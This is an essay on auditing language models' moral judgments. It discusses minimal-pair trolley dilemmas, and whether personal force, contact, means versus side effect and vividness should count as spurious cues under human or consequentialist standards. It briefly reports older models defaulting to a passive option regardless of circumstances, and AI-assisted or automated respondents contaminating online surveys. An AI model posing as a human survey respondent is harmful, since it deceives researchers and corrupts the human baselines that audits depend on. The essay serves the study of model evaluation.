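# Which features of a moral dilemma count as spurious when auditing an AI's ethical judgment

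## What makes a cue spurious in a moral audit

In a behavioural audit, the auditor changes a language model's input and infers what drives its judgments from how its answers change. For moral judgments, the auditor often uses minimal pairs, which are two versions of a dilemma that differ in only one feature. If the model reliably approves of an act in one version and condemns it in the other, that feature caused the difference. To call the difference an error, the auditor also needs a reference standard, meaning an account of which features should change a moral judgment. A spurious cue is a feature that changes the model's judgment when, by that standard, it should not. The font of a dilemma is clearly irrelevant to who may be killed in it, but other features are harder to classify, including several that distinguish two of the best-known cases in moral philosophy.

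### Two trolley cases and four differences

Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in a 1967 essay on abortion, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the trolley problem its name. In both the switch case and the footbridge case, an agent can save five people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death. In the switch case, the agent can turn the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the agent can save the five only by pushing one person off a bridge into the trolley's path.

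Most people nevertheless judge the cases differently. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) presented both cases to 56 young adults and 74 people aged 65 or over in Japan, who rated the sacrifice on a six-point scale from definitely inappropriate to definitely appropriate. Counting the top three points as approval, the study found that 64.61% approved in the switch case and 26.92% in the footbridge case. Participants gave these ratings before reading any of the ChatGPT-written counterarguments that were the study's main subject. The two age groups did not differ significantly on either case. The direction of the gap is better established than its size, because the sample is small and comes from one research group's pool of volunteers, and other surveys have put approval of the switch nearer 90%.

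The two cases cannot explain the gap between them, because four features change at once.

| Feature | What it is | Minimal pair |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Force on the victim that comes directly from the agent's muscles, by hand or through a rigid object such as a pole | The agent shoves the man off the bridge with a pole, or flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under him. |
| Physical contact | The agent's body touches the victim's body | The agent shoves the man off the bridge with bare hands, or with a pole. |
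| Means and side effect | Harm is a means when the plan needs the victim's being affected to succeed, and a side effect when the agent foresees it but the plan does not need it | The agent turns the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five, where the body of a man on the track stops it, or where a heavy weight behind him does. |
| Vividness | How concretely, emotionally or pictorially the text presents a harm, with the facts of the case unchanged | The auditor writes that the trolley crushes one man to death, or writes out the same death with the scream and the broken bones. |

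The footbridge case has personal force, contact and harm as a means, and the switch case has none of them. The footbridge case is usually also more vivid, since the reader pictures a man within arm's reach rather than a figure down the line. If each of these four features is simply present or absent, there are sixteen possible cases, and the classic pair covers two. A model that approves of the switch and refuses the push could be responding to any of the features or to some combination. Their separate effects may not add up to the whole difference between its two answers, because one feature may matter only when another is present. Even the pairs in the table can differ in more than the intended feature. A switch that opens a trapdoor, for example, also lets the agent stand farther away.

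Which of these differences count depends on the moral theory. In consequentialist theories, the rightness of an act depends only on its outcomes. Utilitarianism, the best known of these, adds up the benefits and harms to everyone affected. In its simplest form, it gives the same answer in both trolley cases because the totals are the same, and pushing matters only if it changes the outcome.

Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they bring about the better outcome. Many deontologists think an agent may not use a person merely as a means. Some also accept the doctrine of double effect, which says that a harm can be wrong to cause as a means even if it would be permissible to cause as a side effect. Either idea gives a reason to treat the footbridge case differently from the switch case, but no obvious reason to care whether the agent uses muscular force or touches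 the victim. So a deontologist can agree with the majority about the footbridge case and still think that a model reached the same judgment because of the wrong feature.

### Acceptable answers for bad reasons

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) observes that ethics benchmarks typically count acceptable answers. This method can mislead an auditor because a bad reason can produce a good answer on one case and a terrible one on the next. Suppose a model condemns the footbridge push only because its training text so often pairs shoving with blame. Its answer matches the majority view on that case, but it would also condemn a bystander for rescuing a stranger by shoving them out of the path of a car.

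Haas and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind and several universities, focused on this problem in a roadmap for testing models, published in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance from moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, draws on the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, to define performance as producing morally appropriate outputs and competence as producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace the distinction to Noam Chomsky's contrast between what a speaker knows of a language and what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. They note that we often explain people's performance by their competence. That inference is shaky for a language model, because the model may be reproducing patterns from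 its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

Models learn from text that includes decades of published commentary on the trolley cases, so a correct-looking answer to the footbridge case is weak evidence of ethical judgment. The roadmap proposes writing questions that models have not encountered and varying many parameters in each, some morally relevant and some not. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday is morally irrelevant.

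Spurious cues do change models' moral judgments. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers shifted when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. Newer models have since replaced those tested and may be more consistent. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) found that slightly rewording 30 moral scenarios from earlier research significantly reduced the similarity between human and model ratings, though the size of the reduction varied by model.

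By any reasonable standard, a model's moral judgments should not depend on option labels. The drop that Schröder and colleagues measured, however, shows that the models diverged from people on the reworded scenarios, which counts as a moral failure only if the auditor takes the human ratings as the standard.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of moral competence rely too heavily on prepackaged scenarios that highlight the moral features in advance, and that they score verdicts when they should score reasoning. This criticism also applies to minimal pairs, which are as prepackaged as any trolley case. But comparing the two verdicts in a pair gives some information about reasons that a single verdict doesn't.

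### The central definition

Let J stand for the model's judgment on some scale, for instance the share of runs in which it approves of the act. The auditor presents the case without the feature and then with it. The observed effect is

E = J(with the feature) − J(without the feature).

The reference standard also sets an allowed effect A, the change in judgment that it permits or requires when the auditor adds the feature. A can be zero, a single figure or a range. A cue is spurious, relative to that standard, when E differs from A, or falls outside the range, by more than the run-to-run noise in the model's answers.

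Under this definition, a model can be too sensitive or not sensitive enough. It is too sensitive when its judgment moves more than the standard allows. For example, changing the option labels should not move its judgment at all, since A is zero there. A model can also overreact to a feature that does count. A standard might allow somewhat lower approval when harm is used as a means, but the model might rule out any such action. A model is not sensitive enough when its judgment moves less than the standard requires. If it condemns the lie to the spouse just as harshly after being told about the surprise party, its judgment is wrong even though it is consistent. "Spurious" is an awkward word for this second failure, because the problem is a missing response, but the same subtraction detects it.

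An audit that rewards stability alone will miss insensitivity of this kind. It also makes a moral assumption that is easy to overlook. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) starts from the lack of agreed correct answers against which to grade models, and rejects letting one model grade another, which it likens to "having the students mark each other's homework". It instead checks whether the moral features a model identifies stay the same under changes that should not matter morally. This is sensible, since the researcher no longer needs a correct answer to every case. But "should not matter morally" means that A is zero, and somebody has to defend that claim for each change. One sentence is enough to defend it for a change of names or layout, but defending it for a change from a switch to a push requires a moral theory or a decision to follow public opinion.

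### Why no statistic can label a feature spurious

Data alone cannot settle whether a feature is spurious. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem while studying taste, not ethics. They trained models to predict 317 million human preference judgments about jokes, stories, news articles, proofs and other texts, and had to make sure the models were not relying on irrelevant signals. They define a spurious feature as one that predicts the labels without capturing the construct the researcher wants to measure. Data can show that a feature predicts the labels, but whether it belongs to the construct depends on what the researcher set out to measure.

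One of their datasets, for example, pairs finalists in the *New Yorker* caption contest with other entries. A simple classifier told the two groups apart with a score of 0.996, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The finalists came from the magazine's own system and had typographic quotation marks, while the other captions had straight ones or none. After a first pass at removing such differences, the score fell to 0.730. The high score had made the researchers suspicious, but they could not tell from it what to remove. They removed the quotation marks because they already knew that quotation marks do not make a caption funny, though a study of copy-editing would have needed to measure those same marks.

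Their general procedure has the same structure. They use statistical tests to find signals from outside the text, such as the hour of posting, and features that predict success only because they correlate with something else. For example, first-person narration might predict votes for a story because horror prompts attract both first-person stories and votes. Finally, they ask a language model whether each feature reflects how the item was collected, selected or situated, rather than the quality of the work. Answering that requires a view of what quality is. In a moral audit it would require a view of what matters morally, and an auditor who left that judgment to a model would be relying on the kind of system under audit to set the standard.

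The same argument applies to the trolley cases with little change. With enough runs, an auditor can measure E as precisely as needed, and can also measure how strongly people in different countries disapprove of pushing. But the auditor can't get A from these measurements without first deciding what the audit is supposed to measure, and agreement with people is only one candidate.

### Predicting a population and applying a theory

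Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make that decision precise by separating two tasks that evaluations of moral reasoning tend to conflate. In the moral value problem, the model is given a moral question q and a population π, and must predict P(j | q, π), the share of π that would reach each judgment j. In the moral norm problem, the model is given a question q and a normative theory T, and must give a judgment j with a justification r. The justification counts only if it validly derives j from T's principles and the morally relevant features of the case.

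Kierans and colleagues point out that success at one task does not imply success at the other. If π is the group of participants in Tamura and colleagues' study, a model solves the value problem for the footbridge case by predicting that about 27% will approve, and it needs no reasons. If T is simple utilitarianism, a model solves the norm problem by concluding that the agent should push and deriving this from the five deaths that the push prevents. Almost three quarters of the same participants would disagree with that conclusion.

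The allowed effect, A, is determined differently in each task. For the value problem, A is the shift in the population's own judgments between the two versions of the case. For the norm problem, A depends on whether the principles of T mention the feature or something it brings about. Readers therefore learn little from an auditor's report that a model is "biased by physical contact" unless they know which task the auditor had in mind.

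Kierans and colleagues think the field constantly confuses the two. Their main example is Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological framework that sorts people's moral concerns under headings such as care, fairness and loyalty. It describes what people care about, but benchmark designers use it as though it showed whether a model can apply moral principles. A utilitarian who adds up harms and a Kantian who forbids using people as mere means both care about harm, so a model's high score on care doesn't determine what it ought to do in the footbridge case. The score therefore doesn't settle A for any of the four features.

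A behavioural audit also cannot directly observe everything the norm problem requires, because it infers the model's reasons, r, from changes in its judgment, j. Kierans and colleagues warn that mentioning a consideration is different from incorporating it into the reasoning, and minimal pairs can help reveal the difference. Suppose a model justifies its verdict by saying that the man is used as a means. If the verdict changes when he is pushed with a pole instead of by hand, but not when the harm to him becomes a side effect instead of a means, the stated reason does not drive the verdict. Matching A on every pair is weaker evidence that the model reasons correctly, because the model may still depend on a feature that the auditor did not vary.

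## Human judgment as the standard

An auditor can set the allowed effect, A, by showing both versions of a minimal pair to a sample of people and measuring the change in their approval. This treats the audit as what Kierans and colleagues call a moral value problem.

Suppose people's approval is 20 points lower when the agent shoves the man off the bridge with a pole than when the agent drops him through a trapdoor with a switch. A model whose approval also falls by about 20 points passes the audit, even if no moral theory explains the fall. A model fails if its approval falls by 60 points, stays the same, or rises. Personal force therefore counts as spurious only when its effect on the model's approval differs from its effect on people's.

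The case for this standard starts from the lack of an agreed moral ground truth. Philosophers have argued about the footbridge case for decades, and an auditor who scores models against one theory will fail some of them for raising objections that well-informed people share. An auditor can at least measure what people think. People's judgments are also evidence about moral theories, because philosophers test principles against judgments about cases. The trolley cases exist for that purpose, so an auditor who dismisses those judgments also weakens the support for the theories that might replace them as the standard.

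Most people also recognise cruelty and broken promises without consulting a theory, and they can usually tell a relevant detail from an irrelevant one. People who take a model's advice, or let it act for them, need to predict what it will refuse or recommend, which is easier if the model weighs features roughly as they do. A developer who trained a model to treat pushing and switching alike in trolley problems would impose a view that most of its users probably reject.

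### Estimating the weights

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of such an audit. It used 62 moral dilemmas from four earlier papers, in which researchers had written the stories to vary factors thought to influence moral judgment. For each story, people online gave 25 yes-or-no answers about whether the act was permissible. Two experts labelled every story on five factors: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it involved personal force, whether it would have happened anyway, whether the agent benefited, and whether the agent intervened on the threat or on the victim.

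The weight of a factor f is then a difference between two averages:

Δ(f) = average approval over stories with f − average approval over stories without f.

Approval is the share of people who answered yes or, for most of the models, the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The chat models had to state their answer directly. If Δ for personal force is negative for people and near zero for a model, the model gives personal force too little weight by the human standard.

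Unlike the effect E of a minimal pair, which compares two versions of one story, Δ compares different stories. Nie and colleagues borrowed the estimator from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which the researcher normally assigns features at random so that other differences average out. The features of these 62 stories were not assigned at random, so if the stories with personal force also tend to use harm as a means, part of the weight of one factor will appear under the other. The label "personal" is also broader than muscular force. It covers any agent directly involved in producing the harm, rather than acting indirectly, for instance through a device. A shove with a pole is personal force by the definition used here, but an annotator could reasonably call the pole a device.

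People were less likely to permit harm by personal force, and of the models tested only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared that tendency. People also preferred harm as a side effect to harm as a means, but no model clearly did. Overall agreement was modest. GPT-4 did best, matching people on 41.9% of the moral stories when Nie and colleagues sorted the answers into yes, no and ambiguous. The larger models tended to choose the same passive option whatever the circumstances, and misreading was not the main source of disagreement. In a check of ten moral stories per model on which the model had disagreed with people, GPT-4 never misstated the facts.

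Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores don't describe current systems. The method also needs more people than *MoCa* had. With 25 answers per version, the difference between two versions of a dilemma has a margin of error of up to about 28 percentage points. Pooling many stories reduces that error, but an auditor who wants to estimate A for a single pair to within five points may need almost 800 people per version.

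Later studies have moved to newer models and larger collections of cases. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, a research group on AI and normative theory, lists a test of 52 models on self-driving-car dilemmas, a study that extends such dilemmas to 107 languages, and a comparison of seven models on more than 10,000 disputes from Reddit. The results are mixed. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites two findings from 2025. Grizzard and colleagues found that models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed from them in stable ways, and Cheung and colleagues found that models amplify human cognitive biases in moral decisions.

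Correlation between a model's ratings and people's ratings can hide the error that a behavioural audit looks for, so the auditor has to compare how much each set of ratings changes from case to case. If a model doubles every difference that people make between cases, its ratings correlate perfectly with theirs, but a push changes its ratings twice as much as the human standard allows. A model that rates every act two points more harshly than people do disagrees with them on every case but responds correctly to every feature.

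### Experts in place of the public

One refinement is to ask people who are especially good at moral reasoning. Kilov and colleagues tested whether moral philosophers give better answers than the public, and how models compare with both. Each respondent had to identify the morally relevant features of a dilemma, weight them, give reasons for them, reach an overall judgment and name any missing information. Lay assessors then saw two answers at a time and chose the better one on each task.

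The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking competitors from pairwise contests. Each respondent i has a score βᵢ, and

log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = βᵢ − βⱼ.

The lay answers have a score of zero. On 12 published dilemmas, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so assessors would prefer its answer to the lay one about 58% of the time. None of the six models did significantly worse than lay people on any task. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35 for identifying features, so assessors would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. It and two other models did significantly worse than lay people. Developers have since replaced these models as well.

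The philosophers did no better than lay people on any task. This supports the claim that ordinary people are competent judges, though less strongly than it seems to. The assessors were also lay people, so they would not penalise a blind spot they shared with the lay respondents. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each dilemma, so the baseline represents a good lay answer rather than a typical one.

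Experts had a larger role in *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each set. A language model then checks which criteria an answer meets. The models tested in 2025 met roughly four fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations against each other.

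Zhu and Lazar reply that much of this shortfall comes from the test. Lazar also co-wrote Kilov and colleagues' more pessimistic study. The experts had written lists of criteria while the models had written open-ended answers, so Zhu and Lazar had models write criteria too. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the experts' lists. The same models' open-ended answers had scored 68.2 to 71.9.

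They also argue that many of the experts' criteria break the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. They had one language model rewrite these criteria, 44% of the total, and another review the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The first result is more convincing than the second. It shows that models can list most of what experts consider relevant when asked to. The rewriting let language models set the standard for judging language models, and the resulting test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the new criteria, ahead of the much more capable Gemini 3 Flash at 87.5. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could do well on such a test and still be swayed by irrelevant framing.

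For a minimal pair, expert criteria can establish that a good answer should mention the use of force, but not how far force should move the verdict. Chiu and colleagues designed the criteria that way. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases, the two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. An auditor who wants A from experts still has to ask them for verdicts on both versions.

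### Whose judgment counts

If populations disagree, human judgment does not provide a single standard. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses through a website that presented the switch case, the footbridge case and the loop case, in which the trolley would circle back to the five if one man's body did not stop it. In every country, approval was highest in the switch case (country average 81%), lower in the loop case (72%) and lowest in the footbridge case (51%), but the levels varied widely between countries.

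*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) cites a 2012 comparison by Ahlenius and Tännsjö that shows how much the levels can vary. The table lists the comparison's figures beside the country averages and the Japanese sample from Tamura and colleagues' study.

| Sample | Approve in switch case | Approve in footbridge case | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 countries, average (Awad and colleagues) | 81% | 51% | −30 points |
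| Americans (Ahlenius and Tännsjö) | 81% | 39% | −42 points |
| Chinese (Ahlenius and Tännsjö) | 52% | 22% | −30 points |
| Japanese (Tamura and colleagues) | 65% | 27% | −38 points |

The studies used different questions and recruited participants differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. But an audit of a minimal pair uses the last column, the change between the cases, which varies less than the other columns. American and Chinese respondents differ by 29 points on the switch case but by only 12 on the change. Subtracting one case's figure from the other's removes much of the disagreement about the individual cases.

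Awad and colleagues found that support for sacrifice dropped slightly from the switch case to the loop case, and that this drop looked similar across countries with large samples. The drop from the loop case to the footbridge case was about twice as large and varied more among these countries, which suggests real cultural differences in how people respond to the push. Jiang and Harvey found a related difference between 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. The Chinese participants were less favourable to sacrifice in the switch case but not significantly so in the footbridge case, so the push made less difference to them.

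An auditor can answer this objection by naming the population and treating A as a range. If −30 and −42 are both defensible, a model whose approval drops by 35 points passes, and one whose approval drops by 70 fails by either figure. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A model that approves of the push more than the switch disagrees with the samples from all 42 countries, and Jiang and Harvey describe a later study of 45 countries, by Bago and colleagues, as broadly consistent. But these samples do not represent whole countries. Of the roughly 20,000 people who answered Awad and colleagues' demographic questions, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college.

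The auditor also has to choose which question to ask. Jiang and Harvey asked participants how likely they were to act and how many people in 100 would find the act acceptable. In both countries, the answers about acceptability were more favourable to sacrifice than the answers about acting. A model that matches what people say they would do may therefore fail to match what they think others would accept.

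### When people share a bias

A pattern of moral judgment that all people share could still be mistaken. Kilov and colleagues compare moral judgment with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. If people's aversion to pushing comes from something morally irrelevant, an audit against human judgment still rewards a model for matching it. Awad and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, since they suggest that the shared ordering of the cases reflects basic cognitive processes, which produce shared illusions as well as knowledge.

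Some human responses may also reflect circumstances that don't apply to a model. Awad and colleagues found lower approval of sacrifice in societies where people have few chances to replace their friends and partners. They point out that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, so people may disapprove partly to protect their reputations. In *MoCa*, people were more permissive when the agent's own life was among those saved, while several models leaned the other way. Nie and colleagues commented that we may want this difference, since models are not alive. This exception to the human standard rests on a moral argument that could not have come from the survey data.

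A defender of the standard can answer that the comparison with arithmetic assumes what is in dispute. Nobody can prove that people are wrong about pushing in the way one can prove that they are wrong about division. Anyone who calls the response a bias relies on another moral judgment, such as the conviction that only outcomes matter, which is also human and open to doubt. The standard still catches a model that amplifies a human tendency, as in Cheung and colleagues' study, because the model's answers shift more than people's do.

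A more careful version of the standard uses considered judgments. The auditor shows people both versions of a pair side by side, tells them what differs, and asks whether the difference should matter. If most of them reject their first reaction, A becomes zero. This version answers much of the objection because it no longer counts every reaction as a reason. It is also less simple, because the auditor must decide how much reflection is enough and what information people should have. It still can't identify a bias that survives reflection. The auditor needs an argument from outside the survey to do that, and the human standard can then show at most that the model shares the bias.

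### AI-written answers in the human sample

Using human judgment as the standard also depends on the answers coming from humans. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an automated respondent that could complete online surveys. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response came from a human (abstract reproduced in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

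For an audit, contamination has a predictable direction. Suppose a fraction c of the "human" answers come from a model that responds to the feature just as the audited model does. The measured standard is then (1 − c)A + cE, and the gap between the model and the standard shrinks from E − A to

(1 − c)(E − A).

The audit becomes more lenient because it partly compares the model with itself. The effect is negligible at c = 1%, but the auditor misses about a tenth of the gap at 9% and four-fifths of it at 80%.

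Estimates of c cover that whole range, mainly because they come from different platforms and count different things. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey with open-ended questions in mid-2025. They found signs of AI-assisted answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific, a research platform, and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but they had only about 50 people in each group and couldn't identify AI-written answers with certainty. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants and estimated that about 9% gave AI-assisted or otherwise outsourced answers.

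Fully automated respondents appear to be rarer. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automated agents at rates of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. In *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (Retraction Watch, 2026), Westwood says that outsiders cannot verify the results because Prolific has not released the detector.

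*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The study matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories with their records on one high-quality platform, covering 712,930 submissions. About 1% of the submissions were AI-assisted, with no detectable rise over more than three years, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because workers who cheat heavily may be less willing to donate their histories and the method misses other chatbots. Still, AI assistance on a good platform is probably too rare to change most audit results.

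Half of the assisted submissions involved bounded responses, such as a choice from a list, which the platform's detector for open-ended text does not cover. This gap matters more for moral dilemmas than for most research because trolley studies mostly collect bounded responses, and a yes or no leaves no text to analyse and few keystrokes to log. An auditor can add an open-ended question to expose some of the assisted participants, or check new samples against older ones. The answers that Awad and colleagues analysed, for example, go up to March 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. But older answers may be out of date, because moral opinion changes. The same researchers cite evidence that approval of footbridge-type sacrifices has risen steadily over recent decades.

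## Consequences as the standard

An auditor who suspects that people share a bias about pushing needs an argument that doesn't rest on what people approve of, and consequentialism offers one. On this view, if two acts have the same consequences with the same probabilities, including who lives and dies and how much pain and grief follow, one can't be right and the other wrong. The allowed effect, A, is then zero for all four features.

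The view is most persuasive from the position of the people on the tracks. The man on the bridge dies whether he is shoved or dropped through a trapdoor, and the five die if the agent does nothing. An agent who would open the trapdoor but would not shove lets five people die over a detail of how the sixth would fall. Under this standard, the auditor also doesn't have to choose a population, because A is zero in both Japan and the United States.

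The auditor has to say what counts as an outcome. Someone could consider a death by pushing worse than a death by falling, and so condemn the push while claiming to look only at outcomes. The simple version used here counts deaths and suffering, however they come about.

### Greene's argument about personal force

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), the psychologist Joshua Greene argues that research on moral judgment favours consequentialism. He starts with an uncontroversial example. Research finds that the defendant's race influences juries in death penalty cases, and juries ought to ignore race, so these juries make at least some bad decisions. This conclusion depends on both the research finding and the moral claim.

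The argument about trolley cases has the same form. Its most explicit statement is in Greene (2010), *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, which he circulated as work in progress:

1. The presence or absence of personal force strongly influences people's judgments about trolley cases. (Empirical premise)
2. Personal force makes no difference to whether such an act is morally acceptable. (Moral premise)
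3. So at least one morally irrelevant factor strongly influences these judgments, and they deserve less trust. (Conclusion)

Greene's own experiments support the first premise, since about twice as many people approved when a switch dropped the man as when the agent pushed him. For the second, he relies on a conviction he thinks nearly everyone shares. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) imagines a friend who phones from the tracks for moral advice. You probably wouldn't reply that it depends on whether your friend has to push the man or can use a switch. Cushman and Greene (2011) add that people tend to regard direct physical force as morally irrelevant even though their intuitions respond to it.

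The second premise does not presuppose consequentialism, which is much of the argument's appeal. Deontologists can accept it too, and those who do must admit that something has gone wrong when the pole changes the verdict.

### What the experiments contribute

Greene's earlier versions of the argument relied on brain imaging. He holds a dual-process theory, on which automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as refusing to push, while conscious reasoning drives characteristically consequentialist ones. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, objects that the neuroscience adds nothing to the argument, which rests on the moral premise that a certain feature doesn't matter morally. Brain scans can't establish that premise. The argument would be just as plausible without the word "emotional", or if a single mental faculty produced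 both kinds of judgment. Without the moral premise, the argument needs some weaker inference, for instance that a judgment is unreliable because it is emotional.

Berker grants that it makes no moral difference whether someone harms with bare hands or from a distance, and thinks no reasonable philosopher would dispute this. But he doubts that deontologists are responding to so crude a distinction.

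In his notes, Greene accepts that the argument needs a moral premise that science cannot supply. He maintains that the science still contributes, because nobody could know by reflection alone that juries respond to race or that using a pole affects verdicts about the footbridge case. He also concedes that brain scans are not essential, because behavioural evidence could support the dual-process theory equally well. Berker is therefore right that the imaging is dispensable, but Greene shows that some experiment is still needed to discover which features influence people's judgments.

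An audit also has to support the two premises separately. Minimal pairs can establish the first premise for a model, but data on people cannot establish the second, which is that A is zero. Even Cushman and Greene's observation describes what people think about force, so an auditor who relies on it is again using human judgment as the standard. A consequentialist auditor has to argue instead that only outcomes matter.

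### From one feature to four

The shared conviction about force probably extends to physical contact, but not to harm as a means, which many philosophers consider morally important. Greene accepts that people's judgments also respond to this distinction. He suspects that the response reflects our cognitive limits rather than a deep moral truth, but this claim is much more contested than the one about pushing. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, points out that simply assuming the distinction is irrelevant begs the question against deontologists. An auditor who wants A to be zero for all four features therefore needs to argue for consequentialism as a whole.

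Greene argues that consequentialists attend only to the number of deaths in trolley cases, so their reasoning cannot explain why people judge pushing the man differently from dropping him through a trapdoor. He concludes that the fault must lie with the intuitive responses on which deontologists depend. Berker had already objected that consequentialist reasoning may fail in the opposite way, by ignoring things that matter, such as the fact that the man on the bridge is a separate person whose loss nobody else's gain makes up for. For an auditor, Greene's argument shows that counting deaths is not too sensitive to force, but it leaves open whether this method takes enough account of other features that matter.

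The 2014 article adds an argument that does not depend on any particular feature. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar when we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of it. Automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them, so he argues that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they were reliable on unfamiliar problems. We should therefore rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. Greene counts the trolley cases as unfamiliar and concludes that we should distrust the intuition against pushing.

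Lott replies that the psychology does not determine whether the principle is sound. A good reason why using a person as a means is worse would hold wherever the intuition came from, and without such a reason the principle would be doubtful regardless of the psychology. This reply is convincing when the reasons are decisive one way or the other. Otherwise, people have to decide how much weight the bare intuition deserves, and evidence about its reliability then seems relevant.

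Even so, the evidence about pushing bears on only a small part of deontology. *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* gives the example of hiring a black-market surgeon to kidnap a stranger and remove an eye for a transplant. Greene's early research classed this as an impersonal case, yet 97% of participants judged it inappropriate, and it would be inappropriate under most deontological theories. Someone who stopped caring about personal force could still condemn the surgeon's client for violating the stranger's rights.

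### Why a consequentialist might still refuse to push

Outside a philosopher's example, the four features are often evidence about outcomes. A man's body may not stop a trolley. Berker suggests that some people may also imagine the man fighting back and endangering the agent. Suppose that the one person certainly dies if the agent acts, that the five certainly die otherwise, and that the act saves all five with probability p. The expected number of lives saved, on balance, is

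5p − 1.

The expected net number of lives saved is positive whenever p, the chance of success, is above 20%. A switch that is certain to work saves four lives on balance. A push that works 60% of the time still saves two in expectation, so a consequentialist should be less enthusiastic about it but still approve. At 15%, the expected net number is −0.25, and refusing is correct. Doubts about whether the push will work can therefore justify a different verdict only if they are severe.

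Intuitions may carry information about likely consequences. Greene's 2016 essay favours a theory that types of action acquire an emotional charge from their past consequences. Pushing people has usually hurt them, so pushing feels wrong, and the feeling can persist even when we know that a particular push will have different results. Greene (2017) contrasts his own wariness of intuition with the philosopher Peter Railton's more optimistic view that it can be flexible and smart, reflecting a lifetime of experience. On either view, a dislike of pushing is a reasonable guide when the outcome is unknown. But if the auditor has stated the outcome, a model that also marks the push down because pushes usually end badly is counting the same risk twice.

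A feature of a dilemma can also be evidence about the agent's character. Someone who can push a stranger to his death without hesitation may be dangerous in other situations, so a consequentialist could think the push was right and still distrust the person who did it. The auditor should therefore ask whether the act was right, because a question about blame or trust can have a different answer.

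Finally, a general rule has effects that a single act lacks. If people felt free to push strangers whenever they calculated that it would do more good than harm, some would miscalculate and others would lie about their reasons. Greene does not dispute the argument, made by consequentialists such as R. M. Hare, that simple forms of consequentialism can justify policies that look non-consequentialist. He even says it is good that we don't ordinarily have to think about whether to push people off footbridges.

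### A criterion and a procedure

Hare's position depends on separating a criterion of right action, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the method someone uses to choose. A pilot whose only aim is a safe landing does better following a checklist than working out what is safest from first principles, although the checklist is not what makes the landing safe. Similarly, a consequentialist can hold that only outcomes make acts right and still advise people to follow a firm rule against pushing.

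In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman argues that some of Greene's own arguments imply that people can meet utilitarian standards in their personal conduct only if they believe certain ordinary intuitions are correct, not just useful. Philosophers call a theory self-effacing when it recommends that people not believe it. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick took this possibility seriously.

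If an auditor scores a model's verdicts by the criterion, A is zero whenever the outcomes are equal. If the auditor scores the model's procedure, a strong aversion to pushing might pass, because a model with that aversion might do less harm over thousands of conversations than one that calculates the outcomes each time. Without evidence that the aversion leads to better results, however, the same defence could excuse any response to any feature. Before seeing the model's answers, the auditor should decide whether to score its verdicts or its procedure.

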